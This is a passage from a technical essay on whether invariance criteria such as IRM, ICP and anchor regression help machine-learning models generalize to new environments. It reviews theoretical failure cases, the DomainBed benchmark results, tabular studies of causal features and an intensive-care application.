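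Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. If testing in a few environments shows which relations will hold in others, the invariance standard can identify good features in ways that neither human judgement nor past accuracy can. If it doesn't, or if models that use every feature predict better in new places anyway, there is less reason to discard unstable features. The disagreement is also about authority, because somebody has to choose the environments, and that choice may reintroduce human judgement.

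The standards differ most on features that people cannot perceive. Geirhos and colleagues say that the shortcuts networks learn include high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to people. No person would use such a pattern to recognize a cow, but it may predict well and might even be stable across environments.

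## Whether the environments seen reveal what holds in the unseen

In the example with X1 and X2, two environments were enough to separate the stable feature from the unstable one. Lopez-Paz uses the example to make the broader claim that the invariant regression recovers the process behind the label and predicts well in unseen environments. The invariance standard depends on something close to this claim, because nobody can test a relation in every environment where a model might later run.

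With a small change to the example, two environments are no longer enough. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a model in which X1 has variance 0.5, Y is X1 plus noise of variance 0.5, and X2 is m times Y plus noise of variance 1, with m equal to 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X2 alone is m/(m² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments. X2 is therefore an invariant feature across these two, although the coefficient would be 0.5 at m = 1 and −0.5 at m = −1. ICP would still reject X2, because the variance of the prediction error is 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

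This coincidence depends on two values of m being reciprocals. Gu and colleagues point out that, for causal systems with interventions on the predictors, such accidents have probability zero if the interventions vary at random. That is reassuring when choosing among a short list of measured variables, but less so for a model that learns its own features, since it can search through endless combinations of variables for one whose coefficients happen to match.

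### How many environments a linear model needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out when such a combination exists. In their model, the label is +1 or −1 and comes with two groups of hidden Gaussian features. The stable group has the same relation to the label in every environment. The other group has d_e features, whose average values for each class differ between environments. The predictor's input is a function of all the hidden features, which can in principle be recovered from it. They also assume unlimited data from each of E environments, so any failure comes from the objective, not from small samples.

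If the input is a linear function of the hidden features, the answer depends on whether the number of environments seen, E, is larger than the number of unstable features, d_e. An example with d_e = 2 shows why. Suppose one stable feature averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the two unstable features are the colour and brightness of the background. In the first country, colour averages +2 for cows and −2 for camels, and brightness is unrelated to the animal. In the second country, colour and brightness swap roles. Every feature has a variance of 1 within each class.

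The sum of colour and brightness is stable across the two countries, although neither is stable alone. In both, the sum averages +2 for cows and −2 for camels, with a variance of 2, so the same classifier is best in each. The relation fails in a third country, where cows stand in front of the colours that went with camels in the first two.

| Rule | Accuracy in the two training countries | Accuracy in the third country |
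|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 84% | 84% |
| Colour plus brightness only | 92% | 8% |
| All three features | 96% | 28% |

Minimizing the IRM objective gives the last rule, because it passes the invariance test in training and has the lowest error. Even the rule that ignores the animal has lower training error than the stable one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, whenever E is at most d_e, such a rule can beat the stable one in every environment where the combined unstable signal is stronger than the stable signal and the classes are not too unbalanced.

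The general proof looks for a weighted sum of the unstable features that has the same best classifier in every training environment. Each environment adds one linear equation in the d_e weights. If E is at most d_e and the environments' averages are linearly independent, a nonzero solution exists. If there are more environments than weights, then apart from degenerate cases the only solution is zero, and IRM finds the best invariant predictor. In the example, adding the third country to the training data forces the weight on colour to equal its own negative, so it must be zero, and then the weight on brightness must be zero too.

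This result is sharper than the linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which gave a sufficient number of environments but did not show what happens with fewer. It also depends on the number of unstable features instead of the size of the input. Colored MNIST has in effect one unstable feature, the colour, and two training environments, so it has enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more unstable features than environments. With 1,000 unstable features and ten environments, a representation can keep 991 independent combinations of them and still pass the invariance test. Nobody knows how many unstable features photographs of animals have, but backgrounds, lighting, cameras and seasons would add up quickly. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) also criticises invariance methods for needing many environments, and notes that with only one they reduce to ERM.

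### Hiding the unstable features

When the representation can be nonlinear, extra environments help much less. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that behaves well on nearly all the training data and badly almost everywhere else. The construction relies on high dimensions. With 1,000 unstable features of variance 1, for example, nearly every data point lies at a distance of about 32 from the average of its class and environment. By the theorem's bound, fewer than one training point in ten trillion falls outside the balls of radius 39 around these averages.

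Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the stable features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier uses the weights ERM would choose. On the training data this model is almost identical to the best invariant predictor, so its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero, and it does slightly better on the few points outside the balls. But in a new environment whose averages are far from all the old ones, nearly every point falls outside the balls, and the model predicts as ERM would. If the unstable features have also reversed their relation to the label strongly enough, the theorem implies that the model's error is above 97.5% minus a small correction.

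The construction fails only if the training environments roughly cover the space of possible ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM would probably do just as well in that case. They conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the nonlinear setting, and they extend the result to other objectives, including the one that penalizes differences in risk between environments.

The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the proof supports. The theorem shows that a bad solution with a tiny penalty exists, but not that training would lead to it, and it would be odd for a network to learn a function that switches behaviour at the edge of invisible balls. Kamath and colleagues add that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. Still, the theorem shows that a small training penalty alone cannot guarantee that a model will work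 in new environments.

### Two bits and the scalar test

The scalar test in IRMv1 has a separate problem, which more environments do not fix. Kamath and colleagues use their two-bit version of Colored MNIST, this time with the digit disagreeing with the label only 10% of the time. The colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives each method's predictions and losses (half the squared error) when its objective is solved exactly. In the table, "scalar test" means IRMv1 with an infinitely large penalty.

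| | ERM | Full IRM | Scalar test | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when digit and colour both indicate +1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Prediction when only the digit indicates +1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Loss, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Loss, colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Loss, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

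The rule that the scalar test selects relies on colour more than ERM does and has a worse test loss. It passes the scalar test because its errors cancel. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.95 when digit and colour both indicate +1, and 0.38 when only the digit does. The rule predicts 0.96 and 0.29, which is a little too high in the common case and much too low in the rare one, so rescaling all the predictions by the same number would not help. In the other training environment, the average label in the rare case is 0.50, so the rule does not meet the full definition of an invariant feature.

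Adding any number of training environments in which the colour is wrong up to 28% of the time does not change the selected rule. Raising the penalty makes the result worse here, because it moves the solution from ERM's rule toward the one that relies more on colour. Real networks did not follow the theory exactly. When Kamath and colleagues trained them on images with these settings, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's failure was clearer when the network processed the digit and the colour separately.

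Sampling error can also make a stable feature look unstable. Suppose the digit is wrong exactly 25% of the time in each of three environments, but the rates in the finite samples are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. The average label given the digit is then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498. Kamath and colleagues found that the scalar test, applied strictly to such numbers, leaves only the rule that always predicts zero. IRMv1 allows small differences if λ is moderate, so λ should grow only as the amount of data grows.

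### When stability carries over

Full IRM can also produce a poor predictor, even if every invariant feature can be correctly identified from the training environments. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two features, X1 and X2, each taking the value −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the expected label is 0.3 times X1 given X1 alone, and 0.3 times X2 given X2 alone, but no stable rule can use both. The environments differ in how often X2 is 0, a value that gives no information about the label. If X2 is rarely 0 in training, the rule based on X2 has the lower loss and IRM selects it. In environments where X2 is nearly always 0, that rule is almost useless, while the rule based on X1 works as well as it did in training.

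Kamath and colleagues also ask when a feature that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere. They consider families of environments described by a parameter, such as temperature. Even with infinitely many training environments, invariance in training does not guarantee invariance everywhere if the data are only required to change continuously with the parameter. For example, a relation could hold at every temperature below freezing and start to change above it, and data collected only below freezing would not show the change.

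Two training environments are nearly always enough to identify which representations are invariant across all environments, if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and their probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter that distinguishes environments. An analytic function is determined everywhere by its behaviour on any small stretch. The proof uses the difference between the average labels in two environments for a given feature value. If this difference is not zero everywhere, it is zero only for a negligible set of environments. There are finitely many possible representations, so these exceptions remain negligible in total. Rosenfeld's hidden features are continuous, so there are infinitely many representations, and for any small set of environments one of them will appear invariant by accident. The two-environment result also assumes exact knowledge of each training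 distribution, and no data from the training environments could confirm that unseen ones belong to the same analytic family.

Other replies to these failures add conditions on what the environments share. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that, when the stable features contain all the information about the label, linear classification needs much stronger assumptions than linear regression to generalize to new environments. Suppose the label is whether an animal weighs more than 100 kg, and every training animal weighs less than 50 kg or more than 200 kg. Any cut-off between 50 and 200 kg classifies the training animals perfectly, but a cut-off above 120 kg misclassifies an animal of 120 kg. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the values at two different weights determine the whole line. In classification,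 no method can guarantee success unless the values of the stable features in new environments overlap with those seen in training.

*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) replaces the overlap condition with a weaker one. Roughly, every linear boundary that fits the training animals must also fit the new ones. New animals weighing 300 kg could satisfy this condition even though no training animal was that heavy.

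The 2021 paper also deals with unstable features that take new values. If the outline of an animal identifies it perfectly, a classifier that also puts some weight on the background can still make no errors in training. IRM does not rule it out, since a classifier with no errors is optimal in every environment. In a new environment, an unusually strong background could then outweigh the outline. An information bottleneck constraint limits how much a representation may keep about the input, which favours the model that keeps only the outline. The paper proves that combining this constraint with invariance does much to fix the failures of ERM and IRM, which helps in the noise-free tasks where, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged, IRM alone is of little use.

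Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, separate the conditions a model must meet to do well in every environment from those that would guarantee it. A model must be optimal in all the training environments, and its representation must keep the information the stable features carry. Success would be guaranteed if, for example, the training environments together covered every combination of stable and unstable features, such as cows and camels on every background. Vuong and colleagues stress that nobody can verify such guarantees from a few environments. They also argue that methods that aim for them often discard information the model needs, which helps explain why these methods don't consistently beat ERM. Their data model leaves out unstable features that are effects of the label, such as X2 in the running example. With such a feature, no single rule would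 be optimal in every environment.

Overlap does not remove the problem of unstable features either. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) study a different training objective, which rewards representations that keep each class compact and far from the others. They also require one setting of the objective's internal quantities to be optimal in every environment. In their two-feature model, a representation that uses only the unstable feature meets this requirement. If that feature is wrong 1% of the time in training and 99% of the time in the test, the test error is 99%, even though every possible test input can occur in training and the other feature predicts the label perfectly. The result matters for attempts to borrow IRM's principle, though it does not apply to IRM itself, because sharing an optimum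 across environments helps only if the optimum concerns predicting the label.

A penalty can remove unstable features only to the extent that the training environments make them vary. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, make this exact for a simplified network in which each feature passes through two weights in a row. With one common kind of penalty, a feature disappears when the penalty's strength reaches

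(a²/μ − μ)/γ.

Here a measures the feature's relation to the label in training, γ measures how much the feature varies across environments, and μ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero. With μ = 0.1, a nearly stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 disappears at a penalty strength of 24, while a shortcut with a = 0.8 and γ = 2 disappears at about 3. Any strength in between removes only the shortcut. But if the training environments barely vary the shortcut, so that its γ is also 0.1, it survives up to a strength of 63, and the penalty removes the stable feature first. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors. Wang, He and Cui add that finitely many environments do not determine the true sensitivities without further assumptions about structure or causes.

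Even a feature known to be unstable may do no harm. In the model in Li (2026), *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, a stable feature is right 77.5% of the time and a shortcut is right 90% of the time in training, so ordinary training follows the shortcut. Following the shortcut is still the better choice in a new environment where it is right 85% of the time, but where it is right 35% of the time, the model does worse than guessing. The training data are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which one will occur. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, finds the same limit in a bound on the error in new environments. The bound includes a term for their distance from the training environments, which training cannot reduce.

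### The cost of the search

Even when the environments contain enough information to single out the stable variables, finding them can take too long. ICP tests every subset of variables, and it was an open question whether a faster method existed. Gu and colleagues prove that no method can find the stable variables quickly in the worst case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

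Gu and colleagues study a simplified problem in which the exact variances and covariances of the variables are known in two environments, as if from unlimited data. The task is to decide whether any set of variables is stable, meaning that its best linear coefficients are the same in both environments and not all zero. They show that this is NP-hard by translating 3SAT, a standard hard problem, into it. In 3SAT, one has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a logical formula. The translation turns each formula into two environments, so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one stable set. A fast test for whether a stable set exists would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

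The problem is still hard, in a slightly weaker technical sense, when the two environments single out a best stable set, meaning that adding any variable that improves prediction would make the coefficients differ. So the difficulty does not come from having many equally good answers. Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general either. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant variables, a fast method can predict reasonably well without finding exactly the right variables, but Gu and colleagues argue that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee this for invariant prediction.

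These are worst-case results about choosing among measured variables in linear models. They don't imply that the problem is hard on typical data, and they are not directly about neural networks trained with IRMv1. Gu and colleagues also offer a faster method that works under extra conditions. It adds a penalty on each variable to ordinary regression, based on how much predictions vary across environments when the model includes that variable. Increasing the penalty gradually moves the solution from the most accurate pooled rule to the causal one, much as increasing γ does in anchor regression.

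### What an agent that adapts must know

The results so far concern whether stability leads to good predictions in new environments. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Everitt, instead starts with an agent that already does well under many changes. It measures success by regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible result in the same conditions. The paper proves that any agent with limited regret over a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal. The reverse, that an agent with a causal model can work out a good policy after a shift, was already known.

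The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's behaviour. The running example gives a rough idea of the method. An agent that predicts Y as well as possible will rely mostly on X2 while the instrument works, shift weight toward X1 as the noise in Y shrinks, and drop X2 when the instrument sticks. Someone who watched its predictions under enough such changes could infer that X1 helps produce Y and that X2 is a reading of Y. The paper also demonstrates the recovery on synthetic data.

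The theorem supports one part of the case for the invariance standard. If adapting well requires causal knowledge, then a learner cannot predict well over a wide enough range of conditions without it. This counts against the idea that a sufficiently flexible learner could handle every change with correlations alone.

The theorem gives less support to discarding unstable features. Its agent may use a different policy after each shift, whereas IRM looks for one fixed rule. In the training environments of the running example, the stable rule was far less accurate than the best one, so an agent that always used it would have large regret there. An agent with a causal model would keep X2 and know when to stop trusting it. The theorem also assumes an agent that already succeeds over a large set of shifts, and it does not show how to learn the causal model from a handful of environments.

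## Whether stable features predict better on real data

The failures in the previous section come from proofs and constructed examples, which do not show how often real data resemble those cases. A test on real data needs several training environments and at least one other environment not used in training. Researchers who run such tests usually call an environment a "domain" and call the task of predicting well in a new domain "domain generalization".

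### DomainBed

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the IRM paper a year earlier, ran a comparison that later papers often refer to. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty specialised methods, but they had tested them with different datasets, networks and tuning, so it was hard to tell which gains came from the methods themselves. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test suite, DomainBed, with nine methods, including ERM and IRM, and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets are versions of MNIST, and a third, Terra Incognita, contains camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues. The other four show ordinary objects in several styles or from several sources.

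They hid each domain in turn, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and hidden domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Someone then has to pick one of the 20 models. In ordinary machine learning, the researcher picks the one with the best score on held-back data from the same distribution as the test. Here no such data exist before the model goes into use, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three substitutes:

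- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model that does best on them. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out trains several models with each combination of settings, each time omitting a different training domain, and scores each model on the domain it missed. It assumes that all the domains, old and new, are draws from one larger population of domains.
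- Oracle selection picks the settings that do best on held-back data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark, but it gives some idea of what a method could achieve if tuning were not a problem.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over the hidden domains.

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
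|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

With training-domain validation, IRM's average is a point below ERM's, mostly because of DomainNet. With leave-one-domain-out validation, both averages drop by about three points, to 63.8 for ERM and 62.9 for IRM. With oracle selection, IRM's average is slightly higher than ERM's, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM's average is 1.8 points lower. Neither method has a clear advantage on Terra Incognita, the dataset here most like the cow-on-the-beach example.

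The other seven methods did little better. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the model selection procedures Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. The choice of procedure changed ERM's own average by up to five points, more than the choice of method did in most comparisons.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also beat the best published results they knew of on four datasets, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. Some of the gains reported earlier were therefore probably over a weak version of ERM. They don't claim that no method could improve on ERM. They also question whether some of the tasks are sensible, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons.

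### What the averages hide

The 52% for ERM on Colored MNIST is an average of very different numbers. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments. If the 10% environment is hidden, ERM relies on colour and is right about 10% of the time in the test. If one of the others is hidden, the training data include the 10% environment, and colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples. ERM then relies on the digit, which is right 75% of the time. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is 53%, close to the figure in the table. In two of the three cases, ordinary training drops the unstable feature because the training data include an environment where colour usually disagrees with the label.

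Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, warn that average performance across domains can hide failure in the worst one, and that worst-domain performance is arguably the more meaningful measure. Their method trains two representations, one for stable information and one for domain-specific information. It applies an IRMv1-style penalty to the first and adds a penalty that pushes the two to be independent among examples with the same label. They report that the method is competitive with others on average and better in the worst domain. This is roughly what the theory would predict, since the case for stable rules rests on worst-case performance.

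Model selection has the same problem. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that an unstable correlation in the validation data misleads the choice of model. On Colored MNIST with the 10% environment hidden, a colour rule scores 85% on held-out images from the training domains and a digit rule scores 75%, so selecting by validation accuracy favours the colour rule. Leave-one-domain-out validation does not solve this when there are only two training domains, because each trial model then learns from a single domain, which cannot show which features are unstable.

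The choice of score also matters, because, as Lopez-Paz points out, the usual training loss can get worse while accuracy improves. Suppose there are two classes. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.49, it is wrong and the loss is 0.71. At 0.51 it is right and the loss is 0.67, and at 0.01 it is wrong and the loss is 4.6. A model that gives the correct class 0.49 on each of two examples has an average loss of 0.71 and is never right. Changing those probabilities to 0.51 and 0.01 raises accuracy to 50%, but also raises the average loss to about 2.6.

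### After 2020

Researchers continue to propose invariance methods, but these have not consistently outperformed ERM, and neither have methods based on matched features or data augmentation. In 2025, Vuong and colleagues set out to explain this lack of consistent gains. Eastwood and colleagues found no clear winner on Camelyon17, which is part of WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts.

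Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks or average a network's weights from different moments in its training, have done better. Vuong and colleagues say that ensemble methods such as SWAD beat both ERM and the older specialised methods by a large margin. They argue that this is because averaging helps a model keep all the information about the stable features. Ensembling doesn't require comparing environments, so its success isn't evidence for the invariance standard.

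Researchers have also reported gains from some causal methods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, accept that ERM is competitive under DomainBed's rules but claim that their method compares favourably with the best existing ones. Their network has one branch that recognizes the object and another that recognizes the domain, and a penalty pushes the two branches' features to be independent. They also create artificial domains by randomly changing the style of the network's internal features.

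That last step relies on a person's belief that style does not affect what an object is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation in general as a way to remove features, which works if the practitioner removes the right ones. They banned it for the two MNIST datasets because anyone who knows how those datasets were made also knows which feature to remove. When a method combines an invariance objective with augmentation, only a comparison with ERM under the same augmentation shows what the objective contributes.

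### Causal features in tables

Images make it hard to tell which features a model uses. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, used tables instead, where each column is a named variable. Their 16 prediction tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another.

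Nastl and Hardt used existing knowledge of each subject to select a strict set of features that influence the outcome and a wider set that arguably do. They then compared models restricted to these sets with models that could use every feature.

Nastl and Hardt found that models using all the features were always more accurate than the causal models, both in the training domain and in the new one. The drop in accuracy between the two domains was no smaller for the causal models. They suggest that anyone who wants to generalize to new domains might as well train the best possible model on all available features.

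The first of these findings is consistent with the theory. In the running example, the pooled rule relies almost entirely on X2, the instrument's reading, but it can still predict better than the stable rule when the instrument gets noisier. With s = 10, suppose the noise in X2 has variance v in the new environment instead of 1. The pooled rule's error is then about 0.04 + 0.88v, while the stable rule's is 10. The noise variance would have to become more than eleven times as large before dropping X2 reduced the error. Many real shifts could be large and still be smaller than that.

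The finding about the drop is harder to explain away. In the example, the stable rule's error stays at 10 however X2 changes, so a causal model should at least lose less accuracy than the others when X2 changes. If it loses as much, then the relation between the causal features and the outcome probably changed too, or the causal set was incomplete.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) supports the first of these readings. It reports that several of the features Nastl and Hardt labelled causal show concept shift, meaning that their relation to the outcome changes between domains. It also reports that many non-causal features were stable, which would explain why models with access to them did better. On this view, Nastl and Hardt's study shows that the assumptions behind causal generalization did not hold in these data, but it does not test whether causal features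 generalize better when those assumptions hold.

The reply defends the invariance standard only by separating it from causation, as the example of moonlight and tides already did. Nastl and Hardt's results are fairly strong evidence against the claim they tested, that people can find robust features by thinking about causes. The results don't refute the claim that one should keep whatever features are stable, but that claim is close to a truism if researchers judge stability by looking at the test domain. It is useful only if the stability is visible in the training domains.

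Nastl and Hardt also tried recent causal machine-learning methods for domain generalization, which did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. Those standard models had predicted worse than models trained on all the features, so the causal methods presumably did too. Algorithms for discovering causes from data either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better than the causal features picked by hand. Nastl and Hardt checked that misclassifying a few variables would not change their findings.

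### Intensive care

The clearest success on real data comes from anchor regression, which penalizes a model when its average error differs between environments. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied it to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They expected a benefit because drugs that raise blood pressure do so everywhere, whereas the link between those drugs and death depends on which patients get them. Doctors tend to prescribe them to the sickest patients, so the drugs are associated with a higher death rate, and that association would differ in a hospital with a different prescribing policy.

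The models predicted blood lactate in 4 hours, creatinine (a sign of how well the kidneys work) in 24 hours, circulatory failure within 8 hours and acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Londschien and colleagues tested on each of six core databases after training on the other five. In the main experiments, they used three more databases only for testing, because these differ more from the rest. One comes from a Chinese children's hospital, one contains only patients with suspected infections, and one, from hospitals around Chicago, has sparser records.

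Besides the linear method, they built a version from boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The linear method's worst-case guarantee doesn't carry over to trees. The table shows approximate gains over the same model without the anchor penalty, at penalty strengths that worked well for each database.

| Task and model | Test databases | Gain |
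|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, boosted trees | American multi-hospital, Swiss, older Boston and Chicago | 1% lower squared error |
| Creatinine, boosted trees | Chinese children's hospital | 3% lower squared error |
| Creatinine, linear | Salzburg and both Chinese databases | 1–3% lower squared error |
| Kidney injury, boosted trees | some databases | 1% better precision-recall score |
| Kidney injury, boosted trees | Chinese children's hospital | 4% better precision-recall score |

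To put a gain as small as 1% in practical terms, Londschien and colleagues estimated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. For creatinine, the penalty roughly doubled that number in the best cases, including the older Boston records with trees and the Salzburg data with the linear model. But in the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match even the improved model, so the largest gain in accuracy there was for a model the hospital would soon want to replace with its own.

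Londschien and colleagues tried choosing γ, the strength of the penalty, by leaving out one training database at a time. This usually selected a γ between 1 (no penalty) and 4, which is reasonable for databases like the core ones but too small for the most dissimilar ones, where the penalty could help most. One could instead set γ from prior knowledge of how large the shift will be. But in the linear models, a tenfold increase in ordinary regularization, which keeps coefficients small, lowered the best γ about tenfold, so γ does not simply measure the size of the shift. A hospital with no data of its own for tuning therefore can't get some of the gains in the table, and IRM's gain on Colored MNIST had the same limitation.

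The method was fairly tolerant of violations of its assumptions. The main experiments used the database a patient comes from as the anchor. Diagnosis codes should not qualify as anchors, since hospitals typically assign them at the end of a stay, after other variables have influenced them. The penalty still improved predictions when Londschien and colleagues used the codes this way. They acknowledge that results were not positive everywhere, but many other domain generalization methods had shown little benefit over simple baselines in the setting they chose.

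All this supports a milder practice than the invariance standard recommends. At a moderate γ, the model keeps its unstable features and relies on them a little less. The study also compares the penalty with simply collecting some local data, which is often the better choice. For the linear model, Londschien and colleagues minimize

Σ (y − xβ)² + α‖β − β_source‖²

over the new hospital's patients, where β_source holds the coefficients learned elsewhere and α sets how strongly the new ones stay close to them. For most of the core databases, the outside data were worth between 1,500 and 15,000 local patients. They added nothing once a hospital had between 10,000 and 50,000 patients of its own.

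### Why ERM is hard to beat

These results could mean that the standard is wrong or that the tests were unfair. The standard's defenders have several explanations, each of which a better experiment could test.

Perhaps the benchmarks rarely contain the shift that the standard guards against. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably has little effect on how images relate to labels. If cows in the hidden domain still stand on grass, a model loses no accuracy by relying on grass. A researcher could check this by measuring how well the suspected shortcut alone predicts the label in each test domain. If ERM still matched the invariance methods in domains where the shortcut had clearly reversed, a lack of such shifts could no longer explain the results. Domains chosen this way would favor the invariance methods,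 though, so the researcher would also have to say how often they occur in practice. This explanation covers the most evidence, because it fits both the image results and the stable non-causal features in the tables.

Vuong and colleagues favour a second possibility, that real problems offer too few domains for the guarantees behind these methods to hold. A fair test would split a fixed amount of training data among more and more domains and check whether the invariance methods start to outperform ERM. Any advantage might disappear as more domains are added, since with enough variety ERM also learns to drop the unstable features, as it did in two of the three cases on Colored MNIST. The intensive-care study by Londschien and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. With finer anchors, such as hospital wards or individual patients, the linear model's potential gains appeared for the same three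 databases as before. However, small groups within known hospitals may not vary in the ways that a new hospital does.

Large pre-trained networks may already contain the stable features, which would leave little for an invariance penalty to add to ERM. DomainBed's ERM started from such a network on five of the seven datasets, and IRM's only large gain came on Colored MNIST, where the network was small. This fits the explanation, but Colored MNIST also differs from the other datasets in other ways. Training the same methods on the same images with and without pre-training would separate its effect from those differences. Pre-training doesn't explain Nastl and Hardt's result, since standard models for tables do not start from a large pre-trained network.

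Finally, the objective may be sound but too hard to optimize. Lopez-Paz describes the usual failure of ordinary training as learning a simple pattern for most of the examples and memorizing the exceptions. A network that memorizes the cows on beaches in its training set makes no training errors in any environment, so an invariance penalty has almost nothing left to correct. This explanation can be tested on problems where optimization trouble can't arise. Linear anchor regression has an exact solution, and it brought modest gains. Nastl and Hardt gave their models the causal features directly, so the models didn't have to search for a representation, and they still did worse than models given all the features. The exact solutions in Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example also showed that the scalar test can fail without any trouble in training.

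### Lopez-Paz's reassessment and language models

In 2026, Lopez-Paz conceded that the evidence for IRM was limited, citing DomainBed among other work. He attributed this to the difficulty of the optimization and to how little information labels carry about why they are correct. A label for one of the seven classes in PACS supplies at most 2.8 bits, and many rules, both stable and unstable, would produce the same label.

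Lopez-Paz thinks language models may do better because they write out their reasoning. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" doesn't show what it based that label on, while a language model might write that it doesn't recognize the bird but sees water behind it. He acknowledges that this helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

His procedure treats the context of a question as its environment:

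1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors might change the answer to the question.
2. Have it answer the question once from each of these perspectives. For a set of symptoms, they might be those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist.
3. Ask it what stays the same across the answers, and use that as the final answer. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.
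4. Optionally, train the model further on the question and the final answer.

Self-consistency also generates several answers, but it repeats the same prompt and takes a majority vote. Varying the prompt could expose answers that depend on the question's wording. Lopez-Paz admits that it cannot expose errors shared by the whole training corpus, because the perspectives of a single model are not independent sources. In his Berlin example, the imagined encyclopedist and teacher would probably both repeat the error. For such errors he suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

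The procedure is a sketch, and he reports no experiments with it. A useful first experiment would compare it with self-consistency and a single direct answer, with equal computation for all three. It should include questions on which the most common claim in the training text is false, since there the most probable answer differs from the true one. Recording which perspectives the model proposed would help explain any failures, because their variety limits how good the final answer can be.

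## Who chooses the environments, the variables and the labels

Anyone who applies the definition of an invariant feature has to decide which data count as separate environments, which quantities to test and what the model should predict. Each of these decisions can change which features qualify as invariant.

### Admissible transformations

Nozick's criterion needs a list of admissible transformations, and Woodward's needs a list of changes. Lopez-Paz quotes similar admissions from others. The mathematician Hermann Weyl, who also defined objectivity as invariance, conceded that nature may not clearly determine which transformations to use. Federica Russo's *What Invariance Is and How to Test for It* (2014) considers social scientists who cannot run experiments and instead test whether a causal structure holds in each part of a population. Russo writes that there is no "golden recipe" for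 choosing the parts, because defining the population and its subpopulations is a major challenge of the research. For example, a study of schooling could divide pupils by region, decade or family income, and a relation that holds across regions may not hold across decades.

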